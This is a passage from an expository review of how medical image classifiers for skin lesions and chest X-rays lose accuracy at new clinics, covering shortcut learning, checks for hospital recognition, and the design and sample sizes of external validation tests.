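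This result depends on which network supplies the features, so they also compared the pixels directly. Let P be the distribution of pixel values in one image and Q the distribution in another, with M = (P + Q)/2 as their average. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where the sums run over all pixel values. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose 80% of the pixels in one image are dark and 20% bright, while another image has equal numbers of each. Then M is 65% dark and 35% bright, and the divergence is about 0.07.

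The team drew 250 images from a group, compared them pair by pair with images from the HAM default group, and repeated this 30 times. They chose 250 because the results became stable at about that size. They treated melanomas and moles separately because melanomas tend to be darker, so a group with more of them might otherwise look distant for that reason alone.

On both measures, the BCN and MSK groups were clearly further from the HAM default group than the other HAM groups were, with BCN the furthest. Changing clinic therefore made more difference than changing age or body site within HAM. BCN and MSK groups with young patients or unusual body sites were even further from the HAM default group than the BCN and MSK default groups were, so the two kinds of difference accumulated. Fogelberg and colleagues did not test whether the distances add up exactly.

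As a further check, they trained a classifier to tell the HAM default images from those in each of the other groups. It did poorly when both sets came from the HAM default group, as it should, and much better when the second set came from the BCN or MSK groups.

### How far to trust the distances

Fogelberg and colleagues call the difference between clinics a "technical" shift, which is the weakest step in their study. The collections' metadata don't record which device took each image, so the study uses the clinic as a proxy for the equipment. But patients and curators also differ between clinics. HAM combines images from the Vienna and Queensland clinics, and its curators removed lesions without pigment, while BCN20000 includes lesions with little pigment. Any of these differences could explain the distance between HAM and BCN, and we can't tell from the data how much is due to the dermoscope.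 The study does support the more modest conclusion that images from different collections differ more than images from different age groups or body sites within HAM.

Repeated images of the same lesion weaken the classifier check. The 2024 version of BCN20000 has 18,946 images of 5,583 lesions, more than three per lesion. If one picture of a mole is in the training set and another is in the test set, the classifier can recognise the mole instead of the clinic. Only HAM came with lesion IDs when Fogelberg and colleagues did their work, so they treated the classifier as secondary evidence and used HAM as the only source, both in this study and in *Mitigating the Influence of Domain Shift in Skin Lesion Classification*. The 2024 version of BCN20000 includes lesion IDs, so others could now repeat the check with all images of a lesion on the same side of the split.

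The 30 repetitions gave very similar results, which the team took as a sign of stability. However, a sample of 250 melanomas from a group that has only 15 must repeat the same pictures many times. For such small groups, the similar results show that the calculation is stable, but not that another 15 melanomas would give the same answer.

Measuring melanomas and moles separately also leaves out how common melanomas are relative to moles, which matters in practice. In the HAM default group, the odds of melanoma against mole are 465 to 4,234, or 0.11. They are 0.82 in the HAM head-and-neck group and 0.70 in the BCN default group. Moving from the trunk to the face within HAM therefore changes the odds as much as moving from HAM to Barcelona, although the images differ much less. A clinic that sees mainly facial lesions should expect a large prevalence shift even if its images look familiar.

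The measures also agree less well than the team suggests. The classifier's results correlated with the JS divergence at 0.77 for moles but only weakly, at 0.44, for melanomas. The distances also did not predict where adaptation would help. An adaptation method that the team tried on the same groups failed on the young HAM and MSK patients, although their distances were not unusual.

Fogelberg and colleagues did not group by sex because melanoma is about equally common in men and women, earlier studies had found no link between sex and diagnosis, and no real clinic would have only men or only women. But they were unsure about this choice, since men's and women's skin differs in thickness and hair, and their melanomas tend to occur on different parts of the body. They also listed rulers, black borders and hair as differences still to be examined.

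### When the mix of diagnoses changes

A classifier for many skin conditions can lose accuracy at a new clinic even if it handles each condition exactly as well as before. If πₖ is the share of patients with condition k and aₖ is the accuracy on that condition, then

overall accuracy = Σ πₖ aₖ

Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of eczema cases and 50% of skin infections. Its accuracy is 82% at a clinic where 80% of patients have eczema and 20% have infections, and 70% at a clinic where the two are equally common.

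Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, studied this effect at 22 clinics around San Francisco. Their classifier, developed at Google, takes up to six ordinary photographs and the answers to 25 questions about the patient, and ranks 419 possible conditions. Clinic staff took the photographs in 1,681 cases, and patients took them in 569. The team measured top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which the classifier's three highest-ranked conditions included the leading diagnosis from a panel of three dermatologists.

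The model's top-3 accuracy was 74% for clinician-taken photographs and 71% for patient-taken ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. It was 83% on unseen cases from the kinds of sources used in training. Infections were more common at the San Francisco clinics than in the training data, where acne, eczema, psoriasis and moles were more frequent. When the team drew 500 cases with each kind of photograph to match the mix in the training data, the model's accuracy rose to 84% for clinician-taken and 79% for patient-taken photographs. The accuracy of the clinics' own dermatologists hardly changed (79% to 77% and 87% to 89%), so the new samples were not simply easier.

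The reverse experiment had a smaller effect. When the team resampled the cases from the training sources to match the mix of conditions at the San Francisco clinics, accuracy fell from 83% to 79%. That drop is less than half of the gap, so the mix of conditions probably explains only part of it. The matched sample of patient-taken photographs is also fragile, because drawing 500 cases from 569 leaves little room to change the mix without repeating some. Matching also doesn't help the patients, who still have the conditions that the classifier diagnoses poorly.

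Rikhye and colleagues conclude that it matters little who takes the photograph. The classifier's internal features grouped images by condition and body site but not by photographer. However, when all three panel dermatologists agreed, accuracy was 82% for clinician-taken photographs and 72% for patient-taken ones. Camera information was available for only about 10% of cases. Because both types of picture came from phones, the finding doesn't conflict with Vollmer and colleagues' much larger effect, which came from replacing a dermoscope with an ordinary camera.

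Some of the errors may also be in the reference diagnoses. Dolphin and Knowles compared dermatologists with one another on 78 sets of patients' photographs. One dermatologist's first diagnosis matched the combined first choice of two others only 28.6% of the time. Their selection favoured difficult cases, so agreement is probably higher on typical ones, but the result shows that photographs are often not enough to settle a diagnosis.

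### Unfamiliar conditions and skin tone

Many explanations for classifiers' poor performance at new skin clinics focus on skin tone, because public image collections mostly show light skin. Dermatologists usually describe skin tone with the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (burns easily) to type VI (the darkest skin). In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of skin tone and unfamiliar conditions.

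They compared four networks. One had been trained on skin cancer images from HAM10000 and the 2019 ISIC collection, two (DermLIP and MONET) on a wide range of skin images and text, and one (DINOv3) on general photographs. They froze each network's weights and fitted only a simple final classifier on its features for each test. To test unfamiliar conditions, they used SCIN, which contains patients' photographs of mostly rashes and infections, sorted into seven categories. To test skin tone, they used Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), which has 656 images with similar diagnoses across three skin-tone groups. The table shows balanced accuracy, and the skin-tone gap is the difference between the best and worst groups.

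| Network | Familiar cancers | Unfamiliar conditions | Drop | Skin-tone gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on skin cancer | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| DermLIP | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| MONET | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Unfamiliar conditions reduced the performance of the network trained on skin cancer about three times as much as skin tone did. Because the network had never seen labels for those conditions, Kunwor and colleagues also checked, without training any classifier, whether images of the same condition had similar features. They measured the share of each image's ten nearest neighbours that had the same label, then subtracted the share expected by chance. The result was 0.42 for the cancer images but only 0.06 for SCIN. Training narrowly on cancer seems to have left the network with features that barely distinguish other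 conditions.

They also state that unfamiliar conditions matter more than skin tone for all four networks, but their figures don't support this. The drop and the skin-tone gap are almost equal for DermLIP, and the gap is larger for DINOv3. The scales also differ, since guessing scores 0.5 on the two-way DDI task and about 0.14 on the seven SCIN categories. As a share of the distance between chance and a perfect score, the drop is 0.49 for the cancer network and 0.20 for DermLIP, and the skin-tone gap is 0.28 for both.

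The skin-tone figures are unreliable. Each of the three groups had only 55 to 77 test images, so chance would produce a gap between the best and worst groups even if skin tone had no effect. The cancer network performed worst on the lightest group, while DINOv3 performed worst on the darkest.

Another problem with the first comparison is that the drop mixes a change of condition with a change of camera, since the familiar images came from dermoscopes and the SCIN images from phones. Vollmer and colleagues found a substantial loss from the camera alone. The score of 0.62 may also be too high. The 2019 ISIC collection already includes the HAM10000 images, so the pooled total of 35,346 images counts them twice, and copies could have ended up in both the training and test sets.

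Other work gives more weight to skin tone. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, who introduced DDI in 2022, found that existing classifiers did worse on dark skin and also on uncommon diseases. Kunwor and colleagues accept that skin tone has an effect, citing pooled analyses that estimate it at a few points of AUROC. *CAMEO* (2026) tested whether images resembled the HAM10000 training data, and 93% of a control set passed but only 63 of 100 images of dark skin did. A classifier trained on HAM10000 is therefore extrapolating on more than a third of the dark-skin images, though it won't necessarily get them wrong. Those images may also differ in ways other than skin tone, such as the stage of the lesions.

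Rikhye and colleagues found no link between skin type and errors, but their data included only 63 patients with the two darkest skin types, too few to rule out a moderate gap.

There is good evidence that classifiers trained only on skin cancer lose a lot of accuracy on skin conditions absent from their training data. It is still unclear whether unfamiliar conditions generally reduce accuracy more than skin tone does, partly because the two usually change together. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* describes one way to separate such effects, in which researchers deliberately skew the training data by skin tone, age or sex and observe what each change does. A clinic can't easily run that experiment, but it can count its cases by diagnosis and skin type together. If most of its dark-skinned patients come with infections and most of its light-skinned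 patients with moles, the clinic can learn little about the effect of skin tone from a difference in accuracy between the two groups until it compares patients with the same diagnosis.

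## Checking whether the model recognises the hospital

Hospitals leave traces in their images, such as the style of a corner marker or the grey scale of a particular machine, and a network can learn to recognise them. This matters most when disease is more common in the images from one training hospital than in those from another, because the network can then improve its scores by recognising the hospital, even if it can't detect the disease.

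### How a shortcut forms

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the labels. For an image with label y and score s, the usual loss is

loss = −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

Suppose a network trains on the pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH but can't yet detect pneumonia. The best it can do is give every image the same score, the overall prevalence of 10.3%, for an average loss of 0.331 (with natural logarithms). If it learns only to tell the two hospitals apart, it can score each image by its hospital's prevalence, 0.342 for Mount Sinai and 0.012 for the NIH. This lowers the loss by about a third, to 0.224, even though the network still can't detect pneumonia.

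A network trained on pooled X-rays from two hospitals can lower its loss by recognising the hospital, and lower it further by learning the signs of pneumonia, so training encourages both. But a corner marker is easier to learn than a faint shadow, and the final score mixes the two kinds of evidence. Within the pooled data, the hospital is good evidence, since a Mount Sinai X-ray is more likely to carry a pneumonia label. The score becomes less reliable at a third hospital, where the same visual cues are unrelated to pneumonia or related to it differently.

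### The pneumonia study of 2018

This concern goes back largely to Zech and colleagues, who knew of no earlier study of whether networks that read X-rays perform as well at other hospitals. They used 158,323 frontal X-rays: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from the Indiana network. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept all the Indiana images for external testing. The table gives the AUROC for pneumonia on patients the networks had not seen.

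| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Neither single-hospital model did significantly worse at Indiana than at its own hospital. But Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 95% confidence interval for the Mount Sinai model there runs from 0.674 to 0.838, which doesn't rule out a large drop.

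In the study's best-known result, the jointly trained model fell from 0.931 on the pooled test set to 0.815 at Indiana. Within each hospital, it was about as good as the model trained only there (0.805 against 0.802 at Mount Sinai, 0.733 against 0.750 at the NIH). It also had the highest score of the three models at Indiana, though the intervals overlap widely. Pooling the data therefore did not visibly hurt performance at the new hospital, but it produced an internal score of 0.931 that no hospital would get in use.

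Someone who wants to know whether a model has this problem can follow four steps, three of which come from the same study.

### Train a classifier to name the hospital

The first step is to train a network on the same images with the hospital as the label. Zech and colleagues' network recognised 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%). The metal marker that shows left or right was a strong clue. But when they divided 100 NIH images into 49 squares each, an average of 36 squares per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping the corners would not have hidden the hospital's identity. A later classifier also easily learned to tell four public chest X-ray collections apart, according to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

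A network can also learn to recognise departments within one hospital. One network separated Mount Sinai's portable X-rays by department without a single error, 5,805 from the wards and 449 from the emergency department. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white reversed and with distinctive text. The team noticed these differences only when they looked through the images by hand.

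A positive result shows that the images contain enough information to identify the hospital. It doesn't show that the diagnostic model uses that information, because the hospital classifier is a separate network trained for a different task. Running the test on the diagnostic model's own feature vectors gives more relevant evidence, but it is still not conclusive. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cautions that a scanner or hospital can be decodable from a model's features without the model relying on it. The last layer, with weights w, may not use those features.

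A negative result is only mildly reassuring, since a better classifier might have succeeded.

### Work out what the hospital alone would score

The second step needs no images, only the number of cases with and without the disease at each hospital. Imagine a program that scores every Mount Sinai X-ray 1 and every NIH X-ray 0. Counting a score of 1 as positive, let TPR (the true positive rate) be the program's sensitivity and FPR (the false positive rate) be 1 minus its specificity. In a random pair of one diseased and one healthy case, the diseased case scores higher with probability TPR × (1 − FPR). The two tie, both at 1 or both at 0, with probability TPR × FPR + (1 − TPR) × (1 − FPR). A tie counts as half in the AUROC, so adding the first probability to half of the second gives

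AUROC = (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2

Mount Sinai contributed 14,515 of the 15,868 pneumonia cases, so the TPR is 0.915. It contributed 27,881 of the 138,648 X-rays without pneumonia, so the FPR is 0.201. The AUROC is therefore (1 + 0.915 − 0.201)/2 = 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test set, where the proportions differ slightly.

A high figure here shows that the pooled AUROC is poor evidence of diagnostic skill, because a program that never looks at the lungs scores nearly as well. It doesn't show what the model itself does, which requires comparing the pooled score with the scores within each hospital. About 73% of the pairs in the pooled comparison match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it. To reach 0.931 overall with only 0.805 and 0.733 inside the hospitals, the joint model must have ranked the Mount Sinai patient higher in at least about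 98% of those pairs. Hospital recognition is the obvious explanation, but signs of other illness could also have raised the Mount Sinai patients' scores, since they were sicker in other ways (46% had fluid around the lungs, against 12% at the NIH).

The formula can also show that a shortcut would barely help a classifier. Pneumonia was more common in portable X-rays from Mount Sinai's wards (41.1%) than in those from its emergency department (32.8%). But about 93% of these X-rays came from the wards, so ranking them by department gives an AUROC of only 0.51. The network recognised the department perfectly, but this could hardly have improved its pneumonia predictions.

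### Equalise the prevalence and train again

Zech and colleagues then tested whether a network uses the hospital to predict pneumonia. They drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every cohort had an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%, but the cases were split differently between the hospitals. They trained a new network on each cohort. The hospital-only column below comes from the formula above.

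| Prevalence at NIH / Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Pooled test set | Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The internal score rose as the hospital became more predictive of pneumonia, and with equal prevalence the gap to Indiana almost vanished. This is the strongest evidence in the study because only one thing changed and the team controlled it. The Indiana results are weaker evidence. All four unbalanced networks scored lower there than the balanced one, but with 39 cases the confidence intervals extend about 0.09 on each side, so harm to patients at a new hospital is likely but not demonstrated.

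If balancing disease prevalence across the training hospitals lowers a model's internal score, the model trained on unbalanced data was getting part of its score by recognising the hospital. A stable score doesn't rule out other shortcuts, because a portable machine or a particular ward may still predict disease within each hospital. Balancing also discards data, here all but 20,000 of about 154,500 X-rays.

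A hospital that buys a finished model can't retrain it, but if it has labelled test images from several hospitals, it can resample them so that each hospital has the same disease prevalence. Predicting disease from the source hospital alone then gives an AUROC of 0.5, so any pooled AUROC above that must come from something else. If the model's AUROC drops sharply on the resampled images, the original test overstated its performance.

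### When all the diseased images come from one source

Equalising is impossible if one source has only patients with the disease and the other only patients without it. Recognising the source then gives a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, and so a perfect AUROC. Early COVID-19 datasets were often built this way. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) imitated a typical training set of the time. It combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays from a public online repository, largely cropped from figures in scientific papers, with negatives from the NIH collection. They built a second set from Spanish data, with negatives from PadChest and 1,596 COVID-19 images from hospitals in the same region.

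Models trained on the first set did very well on new images from that set but lost half of their predictive performance on the second, Spanish set. Models trained on the Spanish set also did well on new images from their own set and badly on the other, even though the two halves of the Spanish set came from one region. Simpler networks showed the same gap. The gap also remained when a Spanish image counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labels is an unlikely cause.

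DeGrave and colleagues conclude that shortcuts explain the loss, because genuine signs of disease should carry over. But a change of machine can also hide genuine signs, as the Santander experiment suggests, so this reasoning isn't enough on its own. Their evidence from editing the images, described below, is better.

DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks that had learned to recognise projection or the patient's sex in one dataset could still do so in the other. A model can therefore use such a feature as a shortcut at both hospitals and pass the external test partly because of it. The team estimates that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. The Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington where the team worked, reports that several hospitals had deployed one such model, COVID-Net, though possibly only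 for research.

Later work suggests that careful curation helps avoid shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that were first validated on known shortcuts. They picked up differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, such as markers or positioning.

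### Change the image and count the decisions

The last step is to edit the model's input and see how its score changes. DeGrave and colleagues first used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the most influence on a score, and found that left-right markers often stood out. They then swapped the markers between a COVID-19 image and a negative one. The model's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, about a millionfold increase in the odds, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image. In a control test, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four raised the negative image's score as much. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the odds several hundredfold.

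An edit like this proves that the feature affects the score, which none of the earlier steps can do for a finished model. To find out how often the feature decides a diagnosis in practice, someone has to edit many images and count how many scores cross the threshold.

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), dermatologists in Heidelberg photographed 130 lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, before and after drawing on the skin with a violet surgical marker. A commercially approved classifier raised 17 false alarms on the clean images and 58 on the marked ones, so specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. Sensitivity rose from 95.7% to 100% because the classifier caught one more melanoma. When the team cropped the marked images to the lesion, the classifier raised only three false alarms, fewer than on the clean images, so cropping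 probably removed other distractions as well.

Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, superimposed the scale bars of six manufacturers on images of 130 lesions with the same make-up. Specificity was 87.9% without a bar and fell to between 0% and 43.9% with four of the six. At 0%, the classifier called every benign mole a melanoma. AUROC fell significantly with only two of the bars. The other two harmful bars apparently raised the scores of moles and melanomas alike, so the ranking stayed mostly intact but the threshold was in the wrong place. A clinic could run into this problem just by buying a different dermoscope.

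Both studies used a proprietary classifier, so outsiders couldn't check the suspected cause, an excess of marked melanomas in the training images. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, tested that explanation on public images. They removed the benign lesions with ink from the training data and duplicated the melanomas with ink 20 times. The resulting model had an AUROC of 0.990 on the clean Heidelberg images and 0.902 on the marked ones. A model trained with a similar skew in rulers scored 0.999 on images without rulers and 0.831 on images with them. Skewed training data can therefore produce the effect, though they chose the amount of skew to match the earlier results. Training the network to discard information about the artefact partly repaired the drop, raising the scores on images with artefacts to 0.957 for ink and 0.958 for rulers.

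Shortcuts can also cause a model to miss cancers. According to *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), plasters in dermoscopic data appear mostly beside benign lesions, so a model may treat a plaster as a sign that a lesion is harmless.

At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Young and colleagues made more ordinary edits to skin images, rotating and flipping them and changing the brightness and contrast. Depending on the test set, between 6.5% and 22% of lesions were classified correctly on one version of the image and incorrectly on another, including 16 of 101 lesions in the veterans' hospital set. The typical change in the melanoma probability was only 0.014, so many of these lesions were probably already close to the threshold. The training images had included similar changes, and averaging the predictions over several altered copies at test time did not improve AUROC.

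These edits test whether the model's predictions are stable, but they reveal almost nothing about whether it relies on shortcuts. The angle of a mole doesn't identify the hospital, and a model that relied entirely on ink could pass a rotation test perfectly. The UCSF team's other stress tests examine different weaknesses. On the veterans' images, the model's confidence implied 90.7% accuracy, but its actual accuracy was 77.2%. It also gave two skin conditions missing from its training data about the same melanoma scores as real melanomas.

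Clinics that want a ready-made version of the test can use the 319 dermoscopic images and deliberately degraded copies that Maron, Schlager and colleagues published in *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification*. The changes affected all four networks they tried.

### Hiding the lungs

A crude check is to remove the part of the image that should matter. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on 93,203 PadChest images in five versions, some with the lungs blanked out and some with everything else blanked out. Networks trained and tested with a box covering the lungs still reached an AUROC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia and 0.85 for fluid around the lungs. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the X-ray projection scored 0.60 and 0.72, so those facts explain at most part of the result. Networks trained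 on whole images did better on images with the lungs blanked out than on images showing only the lungs.

This is good evidence that the images contain usable information outside the lungs, but some of it may be medical. Fluid collects in the space around the lungs, and a mask that follows their outline can leave it visible. Blanked-out images also look unlike anything in the training data, which may explain why the model scored poorly when only the lungs were left. In the same test on photographs of the retina, results were near chance once the team hid the optic disc, as expected for a model that doesn't use shortcuts.

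Image generators allow subtler edits. *RoentMod* (2025) adds a single finding to a real X-ray and records whether a model's scores for other findings change. Scores from all the models tested changed in ways that suggest shortcuts. However, some findings do occur together in real patients, so a model that has learned to associate them isn't necessarily wrong.

### Shortcuts that exist at every hospital

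None of the hospital-based checks would find a model's reliance on chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, because hospitals everywhere use them. Zech and colleagues warned that such a model could miss a collapsed lung in patients arriving in an emergency department, who don't have a drain yet. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, cite an earlier network that scored 0.940 for collapsed lung on NIH images with drains and 0.770 on those without. In their own test of MedCLIP, which had learned from X-rays and report text, the gap was much smaller, 0.840 against 0.812.

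Comparisons like this depend on correct drain labels. Software had labelled the drains on the NIH images that showed no collapsed lung, and when Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images, they found a drain in three that were labelled drain-free. Their search for a scanner shortcut in PadChest failed because the test set had only four collapsed lungs from one of the two makes of machine.

Software that bundles many shortcut detectors can make errors of its own. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, planted artificial shortcuts of known strength in feature vectors and ran 12 detectors on them. Three reported a shortcut even when there was none, and four never reported one, so only the other five were informative. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree eliminated the false alarms but missed the weakest shortcut, which only five detectors flagged. A hospital that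 runs such a tool should first test it on data with no shortcut, for example by shuffling the hospital labels, and disregard any detector that still reports one.

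## Testing on the new hospital's images

Searching for shortcuts can show why a model might fail, but not how often it will be right about the target hospital's patients. To estimate that, the hospital needs an external test, in which it runs the model on its own images, compares the answers with diagnoses it trusts, and counts the errors. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the cases and the diagnoses.

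### Designing the test

The hospital should freeze the model's weights, its threshold and the software that prepares the images before anyone looks at a local result. In their comparison of chest X-ray collections, Cohen and colleagues instead chose a new threshold for each test collection, using that collection's own labels. This suited their aim of ruling out bad thresholds as the cause of poor results. A hospital that did the same would overstate the model's performance, because it would be using labels that it won't have in practice.

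Some newer models compare an X-ray with written descriptions of a disease, so the hospital must freeze the wording too. Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tried five sets of wording with four such models. One of the models, CheXficient, had an AUROC for tuberculosis that ranged from 0.622 to 0.835 on the same 1,800 X-rays, depending on the wording.

The test should include consecutive cases, meaning every eligible patient over a set period. Staff who pick cases by hand tend to choose clear ones. Leaving out blurred images also skews the test toward clear cases, so the hospital should count any image that the model rejects or can't process.

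If the hospital also uses local images to adjust the model, no patient should appear in both the adjustment set and the test set. In *NeuroPlast*, Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this kind of overlap on HAM10000, which has several pictures of many lesions. Their model reached 81.7% accuracy when they split the data by image and 79.5% when they kept all pictures of a lesion in the same set. The accuracy of a second network, EfficientNet-B0, fell from 89.9% to 85.0%.

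Collections that seem independent can also contain the same images. Vaussenat and colleagues trained a pneumonia model on children's X-rays from Guangzhou, China, and tested it on the COVID-19 Radiography database, which they describe as coming from Qatar and Bangladesh. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%, with a sensitivity of 99.4% and a specificity of 59.4% on the second database. But that database's documentation lists the Guangzhou collection as the source of its viral pneumonia images. The model had probably seen many of those images in training, so its sensitivity here is not evidence of how well it would detect pneumonia at another hospital.

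The next step is to check that the model's labels mean the same thing as the hospital's. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan needed a common list of findings for four collections. On a radiologist's advice, they counted "lung lesion" in two collections and "mass" or "nodule" in the other two as lung cancer. Many nodules are harmless, so a hospital that tested such a model against confirmed cancers would be measuring its performance on a task it wasn't trained for.

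For X-rays, the reference diagnosis usually comes from a panel of radiologists who read each image separately, without seeing the model's output, and then settle their disagreements. A panel that sees only the image can't confirm an infection, so tests of tuberculosis or pneumonia classifiers should also use laboratory results where they exist.

Biopsy is the most reliable way to diagnose skin cancer, but doctors only biopsy lesions that worry them. *DermAI* (Bezerra, Thyago and colleagues, 2025) describes phone photographs collected at a Brazilian hospital, where the attending dermatologist made the diagnosis and flagged suspicious lesions for biopsy. A melanoma that looked harmless to the dermatologist would be recorded as benign, and a model that also missed it would be scored as correct. Following up lesions that weren't biopsied reduces this problem.

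The hospital should also write down in advance which measures it will report and the lowest result it will accept. Otherwise it could easily pick a flattering measure afterwards. The Guangzhou model, for example, had an AUROC of 0.949 in a test where it raised false alarms on four in ten healthy patients. The most important measures are sensitivity and specificity at the frozen threshold, positive predictive value, and calibration. AUROC helps explain a bad result, because a high AUROC with poor specificity suggests that a new threshold might be enough to fix the problem.

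### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the model finds a share p of n diseased patients. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is then roughly p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). To keep the margin of error down to d, the hospital needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

diseased patients. For a sensitivity of 0.90 and a margin of 0.05, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 139. Dividing by the prevalence gives the number of consecutive images.

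| Sensitivity and margin | Diseased cases | Images at 34% prevalence | Images at 10% | Images at 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 ± 0.10 | 35 | 103 | 350 | 3,500 |
| 0.90 ± 0.05 | 139 | 409 | 1,390 | 13,900 |
| 0.80 ± 0.05 | 246 | 724 | 2,460 | 24,600 |

A hospital with Mount Sinai's pneumonia prevalence could finish the test in weeks, while one with the NIH's would need experts to label about 11,600 X-rays. These totals are averages, and 409 consecutive images at 34% prevalence will include fewer than 139 cases about half the time, so it is better to keep collecting images until there are 139 cases. The same formula gives the margin of error for specificity if the number of healthy patients replaces the number of diseased ones.

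Labelling every image that the model flags but only a sample of the rest saves work, but it gives an unreliable estimate of sensitivity when prevalence is low. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients at 1.2% prevalence, the model flagged 1,096 patients, 108 of them correctly, and missed 12. Suppose experts label all the flagged images and a random tenth of the others. On average, they will find about one of the 12 missed cases, and each one they find counts as ten in the estimate. The estimated sensitivity is 1.00 if they find none, 0.92 if they find one and 0.84 if they find two. They have a 28% chance of finding none.

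Searching the records for 139 diseased patients and adding a random sample of healthy ones works better. The hospital can estimate sensitivity from the first group and specificity from the second, then combine them with its real prevalence to calculate the positive predictive value. But the search finds only cases that doctors recognised, which are probably easier than the ones they missed.

### Early tests between chest X-ray collections

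In *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019) trained the same kind of network on each of four public collections and tested every network on unseen patients from all four. They used only frontal images and counted uncertain labels as negative. The table gives the AUROC averaged over eight labels, including "no finding".

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on PadChest |
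| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.834 | 0.682 | 0.741 | 0.793 |
| CheXpert | 0.793 | 0.804 | 0.786 | 0.816 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.801 | 0.763 | 0.828 | 0.823 |
| PadChest | 0.729 | 0.676 | 0.714 | 0.830 |

The network trained on the local collection did best in every column. The others trailed it by 0.007 to 0.128, so a single number cannot describe a model's external performance. Pooch and colleagues recommended CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR as training data because models trained on them lost the least performance on other collections. They also noted that the two collections used the same labelling software, which may explain part of the advantage. Some of the PadChest results rest on very few cases; its test set has only 33 collapsed lungs.

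Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021) reported a more encouraging result in *CheXternal*. They tested eight models that different groups had trained on CheXpert for a public competition, using 420 NIH X-rays. None did significantly worse than the radiologists in the comparison, and five did significantly better.

They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between a model's yes-or-no answers and the labels, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The models averaged 0.570 on CheXpert images and 0.578 on NIH images, while the radiologists averaged 0.568 and 0.537. For an enlarged heart, the models dropped from 0.643 to 0.517 and the radiologists from 0.566 to 0.492, so the NIH images were probably harder to judge. Comparing the model with people on the same images helps distinguish a weak model from a difficult set of cases.

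The test is limited because the team chose the 420 images to include at least 50 cases of each finding, and different radiologists read the two sets. In a separate experiment, the team changed only how the images were captured, using a phone to photograph CheXpert X-rays on a computer monitor. The models' average AUROC fell by only 0.016, but three of the eight models did significantly worse on the photos than radiologists did on the originals.

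### Disagreement about the labels

Poor results in these tests may come from the labels as well as the models. Cohen and colleagues mostly blame differences in human judgement. They cite a comparison in which two programs labelling the MIMIC-CXR reports disagreed on at most 2.6% of cases for any finding. Three radiologists who relabelled a set of NIH images disagreed more often, on 10% of images for opacity (a hazy or white area in the lung) and 6% for a nodule or mass. When two separate projects relabelled NIH images for opacity, their labels matched with an F1 of only 73%.

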